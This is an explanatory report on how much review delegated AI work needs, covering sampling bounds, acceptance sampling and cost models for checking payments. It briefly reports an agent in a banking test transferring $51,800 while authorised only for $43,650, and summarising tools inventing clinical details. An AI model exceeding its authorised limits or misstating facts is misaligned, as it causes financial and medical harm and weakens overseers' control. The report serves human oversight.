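# How much spot-checking of delegated AI work is enough

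## What checking a share of AI work can and cannot do

Spot-checking means examining some items in a body of work and using the rest unexamined. Factory inspectors, auditors and managers of junior staff do it, as do people who delegate tasks to AI systems. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) treats delegation as a transfer of authority, responsibility and accountability along with the task. But the person or firm that delegated still bears much of the harm from a mistake, and has to decide how many outputs to check and how closely. That decision is hardest when errors are rare and a few of them do severe harm.

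### Payments, code and summaries

Microsoft now offers AI agents (systems that take actions with software tools as well as producing text) that can handle a company's supplier invoices from end to end, according to *Keeping the human in the finance loop* (2026), an article by Braintree, a consultancy that works with the software. Agents can be very good at this sort of work and still make mistakes that cost money. In *Agent Money Benchmark* (2026), a test in which agents make purchases in a marketplace, two of the best models, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.2, completed between 96% and 100% of the tasks in every group. Across all the models, 119 of the 175 failed runs contained a money error. The most common errors were paying twice and paying above the listed price. In *Bank-World* (2026), a test built on banking workflows, one agent read a revised approval request as still pending but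 transferred $51,800 anyway, when it had authority for only $43,650.

Delegation has gone a long way in software. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, report that AI agents write over 90% of the code that goes into the codebase of Anthropic, an AI developer, and that people review less than 0.01% of what agents do inside the leading AI companies. (The second figure counts records of agents at work, so it is not the share of finished code changes that somebody reads.)

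The harm from a bad software change can range from a misplaced button to customers being unable to buy anything. In March 2026 Amazon's website and app failed for some customers, who could not check out. *'Proceed with caution'* (Rogelberg, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that internal documents described a run of incidents with a "high blast radius" and listed AI-assisted changes among the factors. Amazon disputes much of this. It says that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool, that none involved AI-written code, and that the fault in that one case arose when an engineer followed advice the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki.

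Errors in summaries are harder to notice. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran 142 recorded or scripted medical consultations through three commercial products that draft clinical notes. They found at least one verified failure in 31.3% of the 565 notes. One note halved a prescribed dose of paracetamol. Another recorded a definite aspirin allergy for a patient with chest pain, though the patient's answer to the allergy question was inaudible. The same problem occurs in business documents. In June 2026, KPMG withdrew a report on AI agents after several organisations, including UBS and the NHS, said its claims about their use of AI were untrue (Constantin, *KPMG pulled its AI report*, 2026).

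### Terms, and an identity that connects them

Here, an error is anything the owner of the task would send back, such as a wrong figure, a failing test or a fabricated citation (Lijo, 2026, *Counting the Bandages*). The error rate is the share of AI outputs that contain at least one error.

The share of AI work found faulty depends a good deal on what the owner is prepared to send back. When Fox and colleagues kept the reviewing model and the evidence fixed and changed only the instruction, from strict to lenient about what to accept as an error, the share of suspected errors that the model confirmed rose from 9.3% to 79.0%. Depending on the standard, between 28% and 97% of the notes they sampled contained a failure. A firm that wants to compare one month with the next has to set its standard first and keep it the same.

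Severity is how much harm an error does once the work is in use. A severe error does many times as much harm as an ordinary one, or can't be undone.

Coverage is the share of outputs that a reviewer looks at, and review depth is the time and effort the reviewer spends on each. A thought experiment from Lijo shows why the two need separate names. Two analysts each receive an AI draft of a one-page brief with figures from three companies' filings, and two of the figures are wrong. One analyst compares the draft with the filings, corrects both figures and finishes in thirty-four minutes. The other reads the draft, likes it and finishes in six minutes without finding either error. Coverage is 100% in both cases because a person looked at every draft.

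The catch rate is the probability that a reviewer who looks at a faulty output finds the error. It rises with review depth, with diminishing returns. Lijo uses a formula from search theory. If an error takes κ minutes to find on average, a reviewer who looks for V minutes finds it with probability 1 − e^(−V/κ). On that curve, a reviewer who catches 60% of errors in a given time would catch 84% in twice as long and about 94% in three times as long. Real reviewers may well follow a different curve.

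An escaped error is one that is still in the work when somebody uses it. For a faulty item not to escape, a reviewer has to pick it and then has to find the fault. If reviewers pick items at random, the chance of both is coverage multiplied by catch rate, and therefore:

escaped errors per item = error rate × (1 − coverage × catch rate)

The identity assumes that whoever finds an error also fixes it properly. Lijo's formula for escapes is the special case in which a reviewer checks everything. Only the product of coverage and catch rate matters, so a team that checks twice as many items but catches errors at half the rate lets just as many through. Neither factor can fully make up for the other. At a catch rate of 60%, a firm that checks every item still misses 40% of its errors.

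### An example with fixed numbers

Suppose a firm has an AI system draft 10,000 payments a month. The figures below are round ones, for ease of arithmetic.

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Items a month | 10,000 |
| Items with an error | 50 (an error rate of 0.5%) |
| Severe errors among the 50 | 1 |
| Items checked, at random | 500 (coverage of 5%) |
| Catch rate | 60% |
| Cost of one check | $20 |
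| Cost of an ordinary error | $2,000 |
| Cost of the severe error | $1,000,000 |

A random sample of 500 items will contain 2.5 errors on average. Reviewers find 60% of those, or 1.5, so 48.5 of the month's 50 errors escape. The identity gives the same result, since 0.005 × (1 − 0.05 × 0.6) is 0.00485 escaped errors per item, or 48.5 in 10,000.

So the firm spends $10,000 on checks and removes 3% of its errors. More careful reading would barely help. Even if the reviewers caught every error in the payments they checked, 47.5 errors would still escape, because 95% of the payments never reach a reviewer. The severe error has a 5% chance of landing in the sample and a 3% chance of being caught, so it goes through in 97 months out of 100.

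### Catching errors and measuring the error rate

On those figures, a 5% spot check is close to useless as a filter for errors. But people also check work to learn how often it is wrong, so they can decide whether to keep delegating it. Catching errors and measuring the error rate are easy to confuse because both use the same reviewers and the same 500 payments.

The proportion of errors that reviewers catch depends on the share of the work they check, while how well they can measure the error rate depends almost entirely on the number of items they check. Suppose the firm grows to 100,000 payments a month and still checks 500. Its reviewers now catch 0.3% of the errors instead of 3%, but they learn as much about the error rate as before, for the same reason that an opinion poll of a large country needs hardly more respondents than a poll of a small one.

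The firm estimates the true error rate by dividing the rate of errors the reviewers find by their catch rate. An average of 1.5 finds in 500 items is 0.3%, and dividing that by 0.6 gives the true 0.5%. A single month is only a rough guide. In about 22% of months the reviewers will find nothing, even though 50 faulty payments went out or nearly did, and sampling theory limits what the firm can conclude from a clean result.

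Rough knowledge is still enough for some decisions. If an update to the AI system raises the error rate tenfold, to 5%, the sample will hold 25 errors on average, and reviewers will find about 15 instead of one or two. Their chance of finding fewer than five is below one in a thousand, so the firm will know within the month that something has changed. By then the reviewers will have stopped only about 15 of the month's 500 errors. But if the firm then pauses or repairs the system, it will avoid most of the 500 errors that would have followed in each later month, because the decision applies to every later item, including those nobody would have checked.

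To estimate the error rate as well as catch errors, reviewers have to draw their items at random. If they choose payments that look odd, they may well catch more errors, but their count no longer estimates the overall error rate. They also need some idea of their own catch rate. If they grow tired and it slips from 60% to 20% while the AI system stays the same, finds drop from 1.5 a month to 0.5, and the firm may conclude that the system has improved and cut the checks further. Nor can the firm just look up how good the model is. As Lijo points out, the error rate that matters is the one on this kind of task, and it has to come from audited drafts.

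### Why rare but severe errors are the hard case

With no checks, the example firm would lose $98,000 a month to its 49 ordinary errors and $1 million to the severe one, so one payment in 10,000 would account for 91% of the loss.

Random checks will almost certainly not catch that payment, and they also fail to measure how common severe errors are. At 500 checks a month, reviewers would find a severe error about once in 33 months. If severe errors became ten times as common, costing the firm $10 million a month, reviewers would still find none in roughly three months out of four. The overall error rate would give little warning because it would rise only from 50 to 59 faulty payments in 10,000. Reviewers could therefore miss the increase for months, even though the same sample would reveal a tenfold rise in ordinary errors within weeks. Whether the firm should check everything depends on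 what the checks cost and how many errors deeper checks would find.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives some evidence of how common dangerous actions are. In a sample of 998,481 single actions that agents took through the company's public interface, about 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, and 73% appeared to have a human in the loop in some way. The figures cover one company's customers around the start of 2026, nearly half the actions were software engineering, and an AI model classified them. An irreversible action is not necessarily an error. Anthropic's example is an email to a customer, and most such emails are presumably fine. But if irreversible actions went wrong at the example's rate of 0.5%, there would be about four irreversible errors in 100,000 actions, and few of them would cost anything like $1 million. A random sample of ordinary size would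 hardly ever contain an irreversible error.

In *AI Output*, Hom (2026), an internal auditor, recommends matching the amount of checking to the stakes. A summary of a team discussion gets a quick check, while anything that feeds a key decision or a final audit report gets a careful hands-on review every time. This is sensible when the stakes are clear beforehand, as they are with an audit report. It helps less with the example firm's severe error, which may be a payment with a misplaced decimal point in a queue of 9,999 others, unless the firm can sort the queue.

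### What the answer depends on

How much checking is enough depends first on what the sample shows. A month in which checkers find two errors and a month in which they find none are both compatible with an error rate of 0.5%, and with noticeably higher and lower rates. The firm has to decide which of those rates it could accept.

It also depends on what reviewers notice. The 60% in the example is an assumption, and a firm must test its reviewers to learn its own figure. Reviewers can miss even very large errors. In April 2024 Citigroup credited a customer's account with $81 trillion instead of $280, and two employees missed the mistake before a third caught it (Lake, 2025, *Citigroup’s $81 trillion mistake is a warning*). The bank said that neither it nor the client suffered any harm. Two reviewers who each independently caught 60% of errors would both miss 16% of them. Mitchell, Ghosh and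 Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that having an overseer does not ensure reliable oversight. They describe "approval fatigue", in which people who must approve one prompt after another stop paying attention to what they approve. Attention may also fall just because errors are rare. If so, reviewers would catch a smaller share of a better AI system's errors.

Last, the value of spot-checking depends on whether past performance predicts future work. In *The Checking Problem*, Ahuja (2026) tested 72 combinations of four AI models, six kinds of document work from regulated finance, and three set-ups for each kind. In 57 of them, the system got a whole case right in a single run, which is about what a buyer sees in a demonstration. Only 32 met a stricter standard that included at least 99% accuracy over every case and every repeat and, where it applied, the same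 output each time for the same input. One model was right on 92.7% of items overall but on only 31.9% when reconciling a closing balance with a log of transactions. A firm that relied on that model's overall error rate, however carefully measured, would have been badly wrong about its reconciliations. The example firm's 500 checks could mislead it in the same way if they all come from months of routine invoices and the AI system then starts on refunds, or if the vendor replaces the model.

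## Sampling theory: what a clean sample shows about rare errors

In about one month in five, the example firm's reviewers check 500 payments and find no errors, although the error rate is 0.5% every month. So a clean sample can't show that the work is free of errors, but it does make high error rates implausible. A short calculation gives the highest rate that is still plausible.

### The rule of three

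Assume for the moment that reviewers never miss an error. If a share p of all payments is faulty, one payment picked at random is sound with probability 1 − p, and n of them are all sound with probability (1 − p)^n. That probability shrinks as p grows. Statisticians usually draw the line where it reaches 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, and therefore p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

When a sample of n items contains no errors, the upper 95% confidence bound on the error rate is the value p at which a clean sample would occur one time in twenty. If the true error rate were higher than p, a clean sample would be even less likely.

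The rule of three approximates the same bound. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, and ln 0.05 is nearly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. After 500 clean payments, the rule gives 0.6% and the exact formula gives 0.597%. The rule overshoots when n is small. After 10 clean payments, it gives 30%, but the exact bound is 26%.

The rule is best known in medicine. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) reminded surgeons who claimed series of keyhole operations without a death or complication that these could still happen. Drug-safety specialists use 3/n as the upper limit on the rate of a side effect that none of n trial participants had. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out that they can also apply it to subgroups. The same can be done with delegated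 work. If only 20 of the firm's 500 clean payments were refunds, the bound for refunds is 14%. A firm might want this separate bound because a model can do well overall and still fail at one kind of task, as one model did with most reconciliations in Ahuja's tests.

### When reviewers miss errors

*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, advises readers of a "zero events" result to ask how thorough the methods of detection were. With a catch rate below 100%, a checked payment produces a find only if it is faulty and the reviewer notices, which happens with probability p × catch rate. Putting that product in place of p gives

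upper bound = (1 − 0.05^(1/n)) / catch rate, or about 3 / (n × catch rate)

If reviewers catch 60% of the errors in the work they check, 500 checks provide as much evidence as 300 perfect ones, and a month with no errors found bounds the error rate at 1.0% instead of 0.6%. At a 30% catch rate, the bound would be 2.0%. A firm that has never measured its catch rate, for instance by planting errors, doesn't really have a bound.

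The same reasoning applies to months when reviewers do find errors. The constant 3 becomes 4.7 if they find one error, 6.3 if they find two and 7.8 if they find three.

| Errors found in 500 checks | Upper bound if reviewers catch everything | Upper bound at a 60% catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 0.9% | 1.6% |
| 2 | 1.3% | 2.1% |
| 3 | 1.5% | 2.6% |

Veterinary epidemiologists have worked on this problem for four decades, because countries that trade in live animals want to show that their herds are free of a disease, and the tests miss some infected animals. They choose a low prevalence to rule out, then calculate the probability that the whole programme would miss an infection at that level. Meletis, Conrady and colleagues (2024), in *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches*, note that these calculations usually assume no false alarms, because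 officials investigate every positive result until they confirm or dismiss it. A firm can likewise count an error only after someone has verified it.

When the sample is a large part of a small batch, the simple formula is too pessimistic, so statisticians use a version for finite batches. *Pooled samples and eDNA-based detection can facilitate the "clean trade" of aquatic animals* sets it out for a consignment of 100 salamanders, three of them infected. In a batch of 100 payments with three errors, reviewers who check 50 payments and catch 60% of the errors they see have a 66% chance of finding at least one. If they check all 100, they still have a 6% chance of finding none.

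### Severe errors need far larger samples

The firm's monthly sample has only a 5% chance of containing the month's one severe error. To show that the severe-error rate is at most 1 in 10,000, the firm would need perfect reviewers to check about 30,000 payments (3 / 0.0001) and find no severe errors. If reviewers catch only 60% of severe errors, the firm would need 50,000 payments, which would take more than eight years at 500 a month and cost $1 million. Because the true rate is 1 in 10,000, reviewers would probably find some severe errors among them, about three on average.

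The firm could also make the opposite mistake of treating the upper bound as an estimate. If a month's checks find no severe errors, the upper bound on the severe-error rate is 1.0%. At that rate, the firm would have 100 severe errors and lose $100 million a month, and no firm that expected such losses would delegate anything. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that upper bounds chosen to be conservative can backfire when used in further calculations. It recommends a Bayesian approach, in which the analyst expresses existing knowledge as a prior distribution and updates it with the sample.

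Suppose the firm has older records that suggest one severe error in 10,000 payments, and gives them the weight of 10,000 perfectly checked payments. A clean month of 500 checks adds the equivalent of 300 more, which moves the estimate from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 10,300, so it should hardly change anyone's mind about severe errors. Priors meant to express ignorance don't solve the problem, because they give different estimates. A flat prior would lead the firm to expect about 33 severe errors a month, and the Jeffreys prior, another standard choice, about 17. The older records may be wrong too, but people can at least argue about whether they are.

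### A fixed percentage checks too little in small batches

The formula 3/n does not depend on batch size, so a rule such as "review 5% of everything" gives very different amounts of evidence depending on how much work there is.

| Items in the batch | Items checked at 5% | Upper bound if clean, perfect reviewers | Upper bound if clean, 60% catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 10 | 26% | 43% |
| 1,000 | 50 | 5.8% | 9.7% |
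| 10,000 | 500 | 0.6% | 1.0% |
| 100,000 | 5,000 | 0.06% | 0.1% |

*Acceptance Sampling*, a chapter of the textbook *Statistical Quality Control*, describes how factories once routinely inspected a fixed 5, 10 or 20% of each lot and accepted the lot if the sample was clean. This was a mistake because a fixed percentage catches far fewer bad lots when the lots are small. If 4% of the pieces in each lot were defective, inspectors using 10% samples would accept 81% of lots of 50 pieces, 42% of lots of 200, and under 2% of lots of 1,000. This gave suppliers with poor goods a reason to send them in small lots.

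A team that delegates 200 contract summaries a month and checks ten of them learns almost nothing about the error rate if all ten look clean. It does better to choose the upper bound it needs on the error rate, then calculate how many checks that requires. If reviewers catch 60% of errors, a bound of 1% requires 500 clean checks, whether the batch holds 10,000 items or a million. A team with fewer than 500 items can pool several months of the same kind of work, or read everything and accept a looser bound.

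### Acceptance sampling

Once reviewers have a bound, they still need a rule for deciding what to do with the month's payments. In acceptance sampling, they accept or reject a whole batch based on the number of faults they find in a random sample. Industry developed the method for goods, but the US Department of Defense's *Sampling Procedures and Tables for Inspection by Attributes* (1989) also covers data, records and administrative procedures. The department has since dropped that standard, but a civilian successor keeps its central tables.

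The firm first chooses an acceptable quality limit, the highest average error rate it regards as satisfactory over a continuing series of batches. It also chooses an error rate it wants to reject nearly every time. The US standards institute NIST calls this the lot tolerance percent defective in *What kinds of Lot Acceptance Sampling Plans (LASPs) are there?*. The firm then looks for a sample size and an acceptance number, the most faults it can find in the sample and still accept the batch. To compare plans, it plots each plan's operating characteristic curve, which shows the probability of accepting a batch at each true error rate.

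Say the firm can live with 0.5% and wants to stop a batch at 2%. It keeps its sample of 500 and sets the acceptance number at 3. The binomial distribution gives these points on the curve:

| True error rate | Chance of acceptance, perfect reviewers | Chance of acceptance, 60% catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 96% | 99% |
| 0.5% | 76% | 93% |
| 1% | 26% | 65% |
| 2% | 1% | 15% |
| 3% | under 0.1% | 2% |

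With its actual reviewers, the firm would hold back 7% of satisfactory months and let through 15% of bad ones. *Attribute Sampling Plans*, a chapter of Lawson's open textbook, gives the customary targets as 5% and 10%. The firm could roughly meet both with 670 checks and an acceptance number of 4. With 500 checks and an acceptance number of zero, it would hold back 78% of months at an error rate it has called acceptable. Zero looks stricter, and it appeals to people who mistakenly assume that a perfect sample means a perfect batch.

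Reviewers can save effort by sampling in two stages. *Attribute Sampling Plans* compares two plans for a batch of 1,000 items. One uses a single sample of 134, while the other uses a first sample of 88 and adds another 88 only if the first is inconclusive. Both plans accept a batch with 5% defects about 8% of the time, but the two-stage plan needs fewer checks on average. In an example from a US regulation on food containers, reproduced by CustomsMobile, inspectors check 228 containers, find the result inconclusive, check 288 more, and accept the lot if the 516 containers have no more than three defects in total.

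Quality guarantees from manufacturing tables don't hold for document review, because they assume that a full check removes every error. When a factory rejects a batch, inspectors often check every remaining item and replace the faulty ones. The standard formula for the average error rate that remains is acceptance probability × error rate × the unsampled share of the batch. For the firm's plan at a 2% error rate, it gives 0.02%. If reviewers catch only 60% of errors, 40% survive even in the rejected batches, and the average rises to 0.97%, about fifty times as much.

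Rejecting a batch is also less informative when the error rate is stable. *Acceptance Sampling* works through a case in which a stable process turns out 4% defective pieces and inspectors take five pieces from each lot of 50, rejecting the lot if they find any fault. They reject 18.5% of lots, yet the accepted ones still average 3.6% defective, because the lots differed only by chance. Similarly, if an AI system errs at the same rate every month, a month in which checkers find four errors was mostly an unlucky one, and holding back that month's work does little good. Acceptance sampling is useful when quality varies from batch to batch by more than chance, for example because some batches come from a new supplier or an unfamiliar form.

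The 1989 standard uses switching rules to handle changes over time. Inspectors start on a normal plan. If they reject two batches within any run of five or fewer, they move to a tightened plan, and they return to normal after accepting five in a row. They can move to a reduced plan after accepting ten batches in a row, provided there were few defects in total and production is steady. A single rejection or any irregularity in production ends the reduced plan. After five rejections under tightened inspection, they stop accepting batches under these plans until the supplier has corrected the problem. In one set of plans in Lawson's book, normal inspection checks 125 items and allows at most five defects, tightened inspection checks 125 and allows at most three, and reduced inspection checks only 50. A later military standard, *MIL-STD-1916*, also requires that someone correct the cause of the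 defects before inspectors leave the tightened plan.

Firms that cut their checks after a few quiet weeks could learn from these rules, which relax checks slowly and tighten them quickly. But the rules offer little help with severe errors. The Department of Defense standard lets a firm set a separate limit for each class of defect, but the lowest limit in its tables is 0.01%, the same as the severe-error rate in the example. A plan for that limit would accept most batches in which one item in 10,000 is severely wrong, because such plans are designed to accept batches at the limit.

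### Continuous sampling

Many AI systems deliver payments, replies or code changes one at a time rather than in batches, and people use them at once. Harold Dodge, who had helped to invent acceptance sampling at Bell Telephone Laboratories, published a plan for inspecting such streams in 1943. As Hryniewicz (2011) describes it in *Acceptance Sampling of Discrete Continuous Processes*, inspectors check every item until they have seen i sound ones in a row, then check only a fraction f, picked at random. When they find a fault, they check every item again until they have seen another i sound ones in a row.

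Over time, the share of items they check is

coverage = f / (f + (1 − f) × (1 − p)^i)

where p is the rate at which checks turn up faults, so that with imperfect reviewers it is the error rate times the catch rate. Take f = 5% and i = 200 for the example firm. In ordinary times its reviewers would check about 8.8% of payments. They would return to full checking roughly every three weeks, for about 275 payments on average. If the error rate rose to 5%, they would find the first fault after about 670 payments, or two days, and from then on the plan would keep them checking nearly everything, with long-run coverage of 96%. About 212 of the month's 500 errors would then escape. With a fixed 5% check and no other response, 485 would.

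If reviewers catch and correct every fault they look at and the error rate is stable, Dodge's plan guarantees that no more than 0.76% of items will be faulty on average after inspection with these settings, however bad the process is. Lieberman (1953), in *A Note on Dodge's Continuous Inspection Plan*, proved that a limit exists even when the process is not stable, but it rises to 8.6% for the same settings. Hryniewicz reports a later finding that only an omniscient "evil demon" trying to outsmart the inspector would produce that worst case, so the practical figure should be much lower. Missed errors are a more serious problem than an unstable process. If reviewers catch only 60% of errors, there is no such ceiling, because even full checking lets 40% through at any error rate. At an error rate of 5%, about 2.1% of payments would go out faulty.

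Hryniewicz considers the switch to full checking after a single fault the plan's weakest point, because frequent switching disrupts how the work is organised. In a 1951 variant, inspectors return to full checking only if they find a second fault soon after the first. The example firm's errors are rare enough that it could probably use the original rule, if it can find people to do a few hundred extra checks at short notice.

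### Random selection, independence and stability

The formulas so far assume that reviewers pick items at random. In practice they may take the payments at the top of the queue, or the short ones, and a clean result then describes only those payments. Meletis and colleagues, writing about testing animals for infection, observe that the textbook method assumes a perfect test, equal risk for every animal and an equal chance of each being tested, and that these assumptions usually fail. They add that officials can take advantage of this by deliberately testing the animals most likely to be infected.

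Independence is harder to judge. An AI system that misreads one supplier's invoice template may well misread every invoice from that supplier. If reviewers check m items from each cluster of similar ones, the sample is worth less than its size, by a factor known as the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × correlation

The correlation runs from 0, when items in a cluster are no more alike than any others, to 1, when they are all right or all wrong together. Stevenson (2021), in *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research*, gives the example of a survey of donated cooking stoves, with 75 households in each village and a correlation of 0.2. The design effect is 15.8, so the survey needs almost 16 times as many households as a simple random sample.

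Suppose the firm's reviewers take 20 payments from each of 25 suppliers, and the correlation between errors within a supplier is 0.1. The design effect is 2.9, so the 500 checks are equivalent to about 172 independent ones, and a clean result puts an upper bound of 2.9% on the error rate instead of 1.0%. If the correlation were 1, the 500 checks would be equivalent to 25. Picking payments at random from the whole month largely avoids this problem, because few suppliers will then contribute more than one or two payments, but checking a single day's run for convenience reintroduces it.

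A firm can apply past results to current work only if the process is stable. To bound the rate of severe errors by pooling eight years of checks, the firm would need the mix of work and the AI system to stay the same for all eight years. If it replaced the model even once, it could not pool the checks from before and after the change.

### Stratified and value-weighted samples

Reviewers can give some items a higher chance of selection than others and still have a random sample. They divide the payments into groups (strata), sample each at its own rate, and correct for the different rates afterwards. Suppose 200 of the 10,000 payments exceed $50,000. If the firm checked 500 payments drawn at random from the full 10,000, about ten of them would be over $50,000. The firm could instead check all 200 large payments and choose the other 300 at random from the remaining 9,800.

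If reviewers then find two errors among the large payments and one among the others, the raw rate of 3 in 500, or 0.6%, is misleading. Each small payment they checked stands for about 33 like it, so the three errors represent 2 + 33 = 35 payments in 10,000, or 0.35%. This method, called inverse-probability weighting, counts each error in inverse proportion to its payment's chance of being selected. Dividing 0.35% by the catch rate gives an estimate of 0.58%. Choosing the groups means sorting the work by risk.

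Auditors use value-weighted sampling, which makes a payment's chance of selection proportional to its amount. Suppose a month's payments add up to $50 million. A reviewer lists them with a running total, picks a random dollar within the first $100,000, and selects the payment that contains it. The reviewer then selects the payment containing each 100,000th dollar after that, which gives 500 selections. A $2,000 payment has a 2% chance of selection, and every payment of $100,000 or more is certain to be selected.

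If the severe error in the example is a misplaced decimal point that turned a small invoice into a $1 million payment, weighting the sample by value raises the chance of catching it from 3% to 60% without adding any checks. This gain depends on the harm being visible in the amount. If the severe error is a modest payment to a sanctioned company, or a misplaced decimal point that made a payment too small, value weighting makes that payment less likely to be checked.

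The rule of three also applies to dollars. If none of the 500 selected dollars belongs to a faulty payment, at most about 0.6% of all the dollars do, or $300,000 of the $50 million. If checking catches only 60% of faulty payments, that limit rises to $500,000. The share of payments that are faulty becomes harder to estimate, because one faulty $2,000 payment in the sample counts as 50 in the estimate.

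### How machine ratings reduce the number of human reviews

A firm can also have a second language model (an "LLM judge") rate all N items, and have people rate a random subsample of n to correct for the judge's errors. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, asks how many human reviews this requires. The estimate is the judge's average rating, adjusted by the average gap between human and judge ratings in the subsample, with inverse-probability weights if some items were more likely to be selected than others. A poor judge makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it, because the firm itself sets each item's chance of human review.

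The saving depends on R², the share of the variation in human ratings that the machine ratings predict. If a study would need n* human reviews without a judge, then however many items the judge rates, the number of human reviews can't fall below

n* × (1 − R²)

In one of Kim's examples, n* is 200 and R² is 0.7, so the floor is 60. With 2,000 machine ratings, 65 human reviews are enough. The human reviews should also go mainly where the judge is weak. With 500 items on which R² is 0.8 and another 500 on which it is 0.3, the best split is 33 human reviews in the first group and 61 in the second. A badly chosen split needs 195 in total for the same precision. But the gain over a uniform rate is modest, at most 12.9% in the cases Kim compares.

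Rare errors make a high R² difficult to reach. Suppose a judge flags 80% of the example firm's faulty payments and 1% of the sound ones. It would flag about 140 payments, 40 of them correctly. R² would be 0.23, and the firm would still need about 390 human reviews to match the precision of 500 without the judge. If the judge flagged only 0.1% of sound payments, R² would rise to 0.64 and the firm would need about 190 reviews. The firm has to run a pilot study to find out which of these judges it has, and Kim cautions that a pilot that overstates R² leads to too few human reviews.

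Kim's method also treats the human rating as correct. For the example firm, it therefore estimates how many errors the reviewers would find if they read all 10,000 payments, which is 30, rather than the 50 errors the payments contain. The firm must still divide the estimate by the reviewers' catch rate, because adding machine ratings does not correct for errors the reviewers miss.

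## Cost models: how deeply each item should be checked

Even if the example firm knew its error rate exactly, it would still have to decide whether a $20 check is worth buying, which depends on how much loss the check prevents. Quality engineers worked out the simplest version of this comparison for factory parts. In that version, a factory should check every part or none, rather than spot-check.

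### Deming's all-or-none rule

The rule comes from W. Edwards Deming, a statistician known for his work on quality with Japanese manufacturers. Deming, in *Calidad, productividad y competitividad* (the Spanish edition of his 1986 book *Out of the Crisis*), considers a factory that buys parts and builds them into a product. Inspecting one part costs k1. If a faulty part gets into a product, taking the product apart, repairing it and testing it again costs k2. When a share p of the parts is faulty, leaving a part uninspected costs p × k2 on average, so inspection pays if

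p > k1 / k2

The ratio on the right is the break-even error rate. Above it the factory should inspect every part, and below it none.

The factory's cheapest choice is to inspect either every part or none. If it inspects a random fraction f, its average cost per part is f × k1 + (1 − f) × p × k2. This is a straight line in f, so it is lowest when f is 0 or 1. If inspecting one part saves money, so does inspecting the next, because nothing distinguishes them beforehand.

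In one of Deming's cases, about 2.5% of the aluminium blanks for computer disks had a visible fault. Checking a blank cost 7 cents, and a faulty one ruined $11 of work. Inspectors looked at 65 blanks in every 1,000. Deming put the cost at 39 cents a blank under this plan, 40 cents with no inspection and 20 cents with full inspection, so the plan saved only 1 cent of a possible 20. Inspecting too much can also waste money. SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) gives an example from the same book, in which a television maker tested every circuit it bought, at 30 cents each, to avoid $30 repairs. Testing would have broken even if 1% of the circuits had been faulty, but only 0.015% were, so it wasted nearly $18 on every set of 60 circuits.

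If reviewers miss some errors, the break-even rate rises, but the choice is still all or nothing:

break-even error rate = cost of a check / (catch rate × cost of an error)

For the example firm's ordinary errors, the break-even error rate is 20 / (0.6 × 2,000), or about 1.7%. Only 0.49% of payments contain an ordinary error, so a $20 check saves about $6 on average, and checking isn't worthwhile for these errors alone. But the one severe error in 10,000 payments adds $100 to the expected loss on each payment. Including it raises the average saving to about $66 per check, so on these figures the firm should check every payment.

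| Coverage | Monthly cost of checks | Monthly loss from escaped errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $1,098,000 | $1,098,000 |
| 5% | $10,000 | $1,065,060 | $1,075,060 |
| 100% | $200,000 | $439,200 | $639,200 |

Deming's factory tests every finished product before shipping, so a faulty part leads to a repair and never reaches a customer. The firm has no such safeguard, so once it pays a wrong invoice, the money is gone.

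### What a random sample is still good for

The rule needs a known, stable error rate. Under those conditions, lots differ only by chance. Deming proves that using a sample to decide what to do with the rest of a lot is then no better than tossing a coin, and it costs more.

The proof assumes the long-run rate is known. For a new AI system nobody knows the rate, and a vendor can change it overnight, so a sample can still be worth its cost for what it reveals about the rate. Deming warns against a "no inspection" rule for people who don't know the quality they are getting. SPC for Excel adds that even a factory on the "no inspection" side of the line has to check enough parts to know that the supplier's process is stable. According to Baudin (2017), lean manufacturers accept shipments from trusted suppliers without inspection, but inspect every unit of new items, or of items from suppliers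 they don't trust, until the situation improves.

Leaving aside the severe error for now, the firm's 500 checks cost $10,000 a month and prevent about $2,900 of loss, so the firm pays about $7,100 a month for information. If an update raised the error rate to 5%, each check would prevent $60 of loss, and checking all 10,000 payments would save about $400,000 a month after the cost of the checks. The sample would reveal a jump of that size within the month. By this rough calculation, the sample pays for itself if it lets the firm discover such a jump one month earlier once every four or five years.

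Without checking a sample, a firm may mistake a lack of reported defects for quality. Deming (1975), in *On Some Statistical Aids Toward Economic Production*, mentions a company that reduced the number of defects it found by removing eight of its ten inspectors. Customers later returned the faulty goods.

Deming also considers quality that swings unpredictably from one side of the break-even rate to the other, which he calls a state of chaos. For this he recommends rules from Joyce Orsini's 1982 dissertation. Under these rules, an inspector checks everything if an error costs at least 1,000 times as much as a check, and nothing if it costs less than ten times as much. In between, the inspector tests 200 items from each lot and goes through the rest only if any of the 200 is faulty.

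Whether the example firm is above Orsini's upper line depends on how it measures the cost of an error. An ordinary error costs 100 times as much as a check, which means the firm should test 200 payments. The average cost of all 50 errors, including the severe one, is about 1,100 times that of a check, so on that basis the firm should check every payment. But checks recover only 60% of that cost, which lowers the ratio to about 660 and the sample back to 200. A sample of 200 has a 2% chance of containing the month's severe error.

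With the example's other figures unchanged, full checking pays for itself if severe errors occur in at least about one in 42,500 payments, or one every four months. The firm should therefore check everything if severe errors happen once a month, and nothing if they happen once a year. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 42,500, its reviewers would need to check more than 210,000 payments without finding a severe error. That would take 35 years at 500 payments a month. The firm has to judge how common severe errors are by other means, such as its own and other firms' records of large losses, or a careful look at what could go wrong with a payment.

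### Checking as a search

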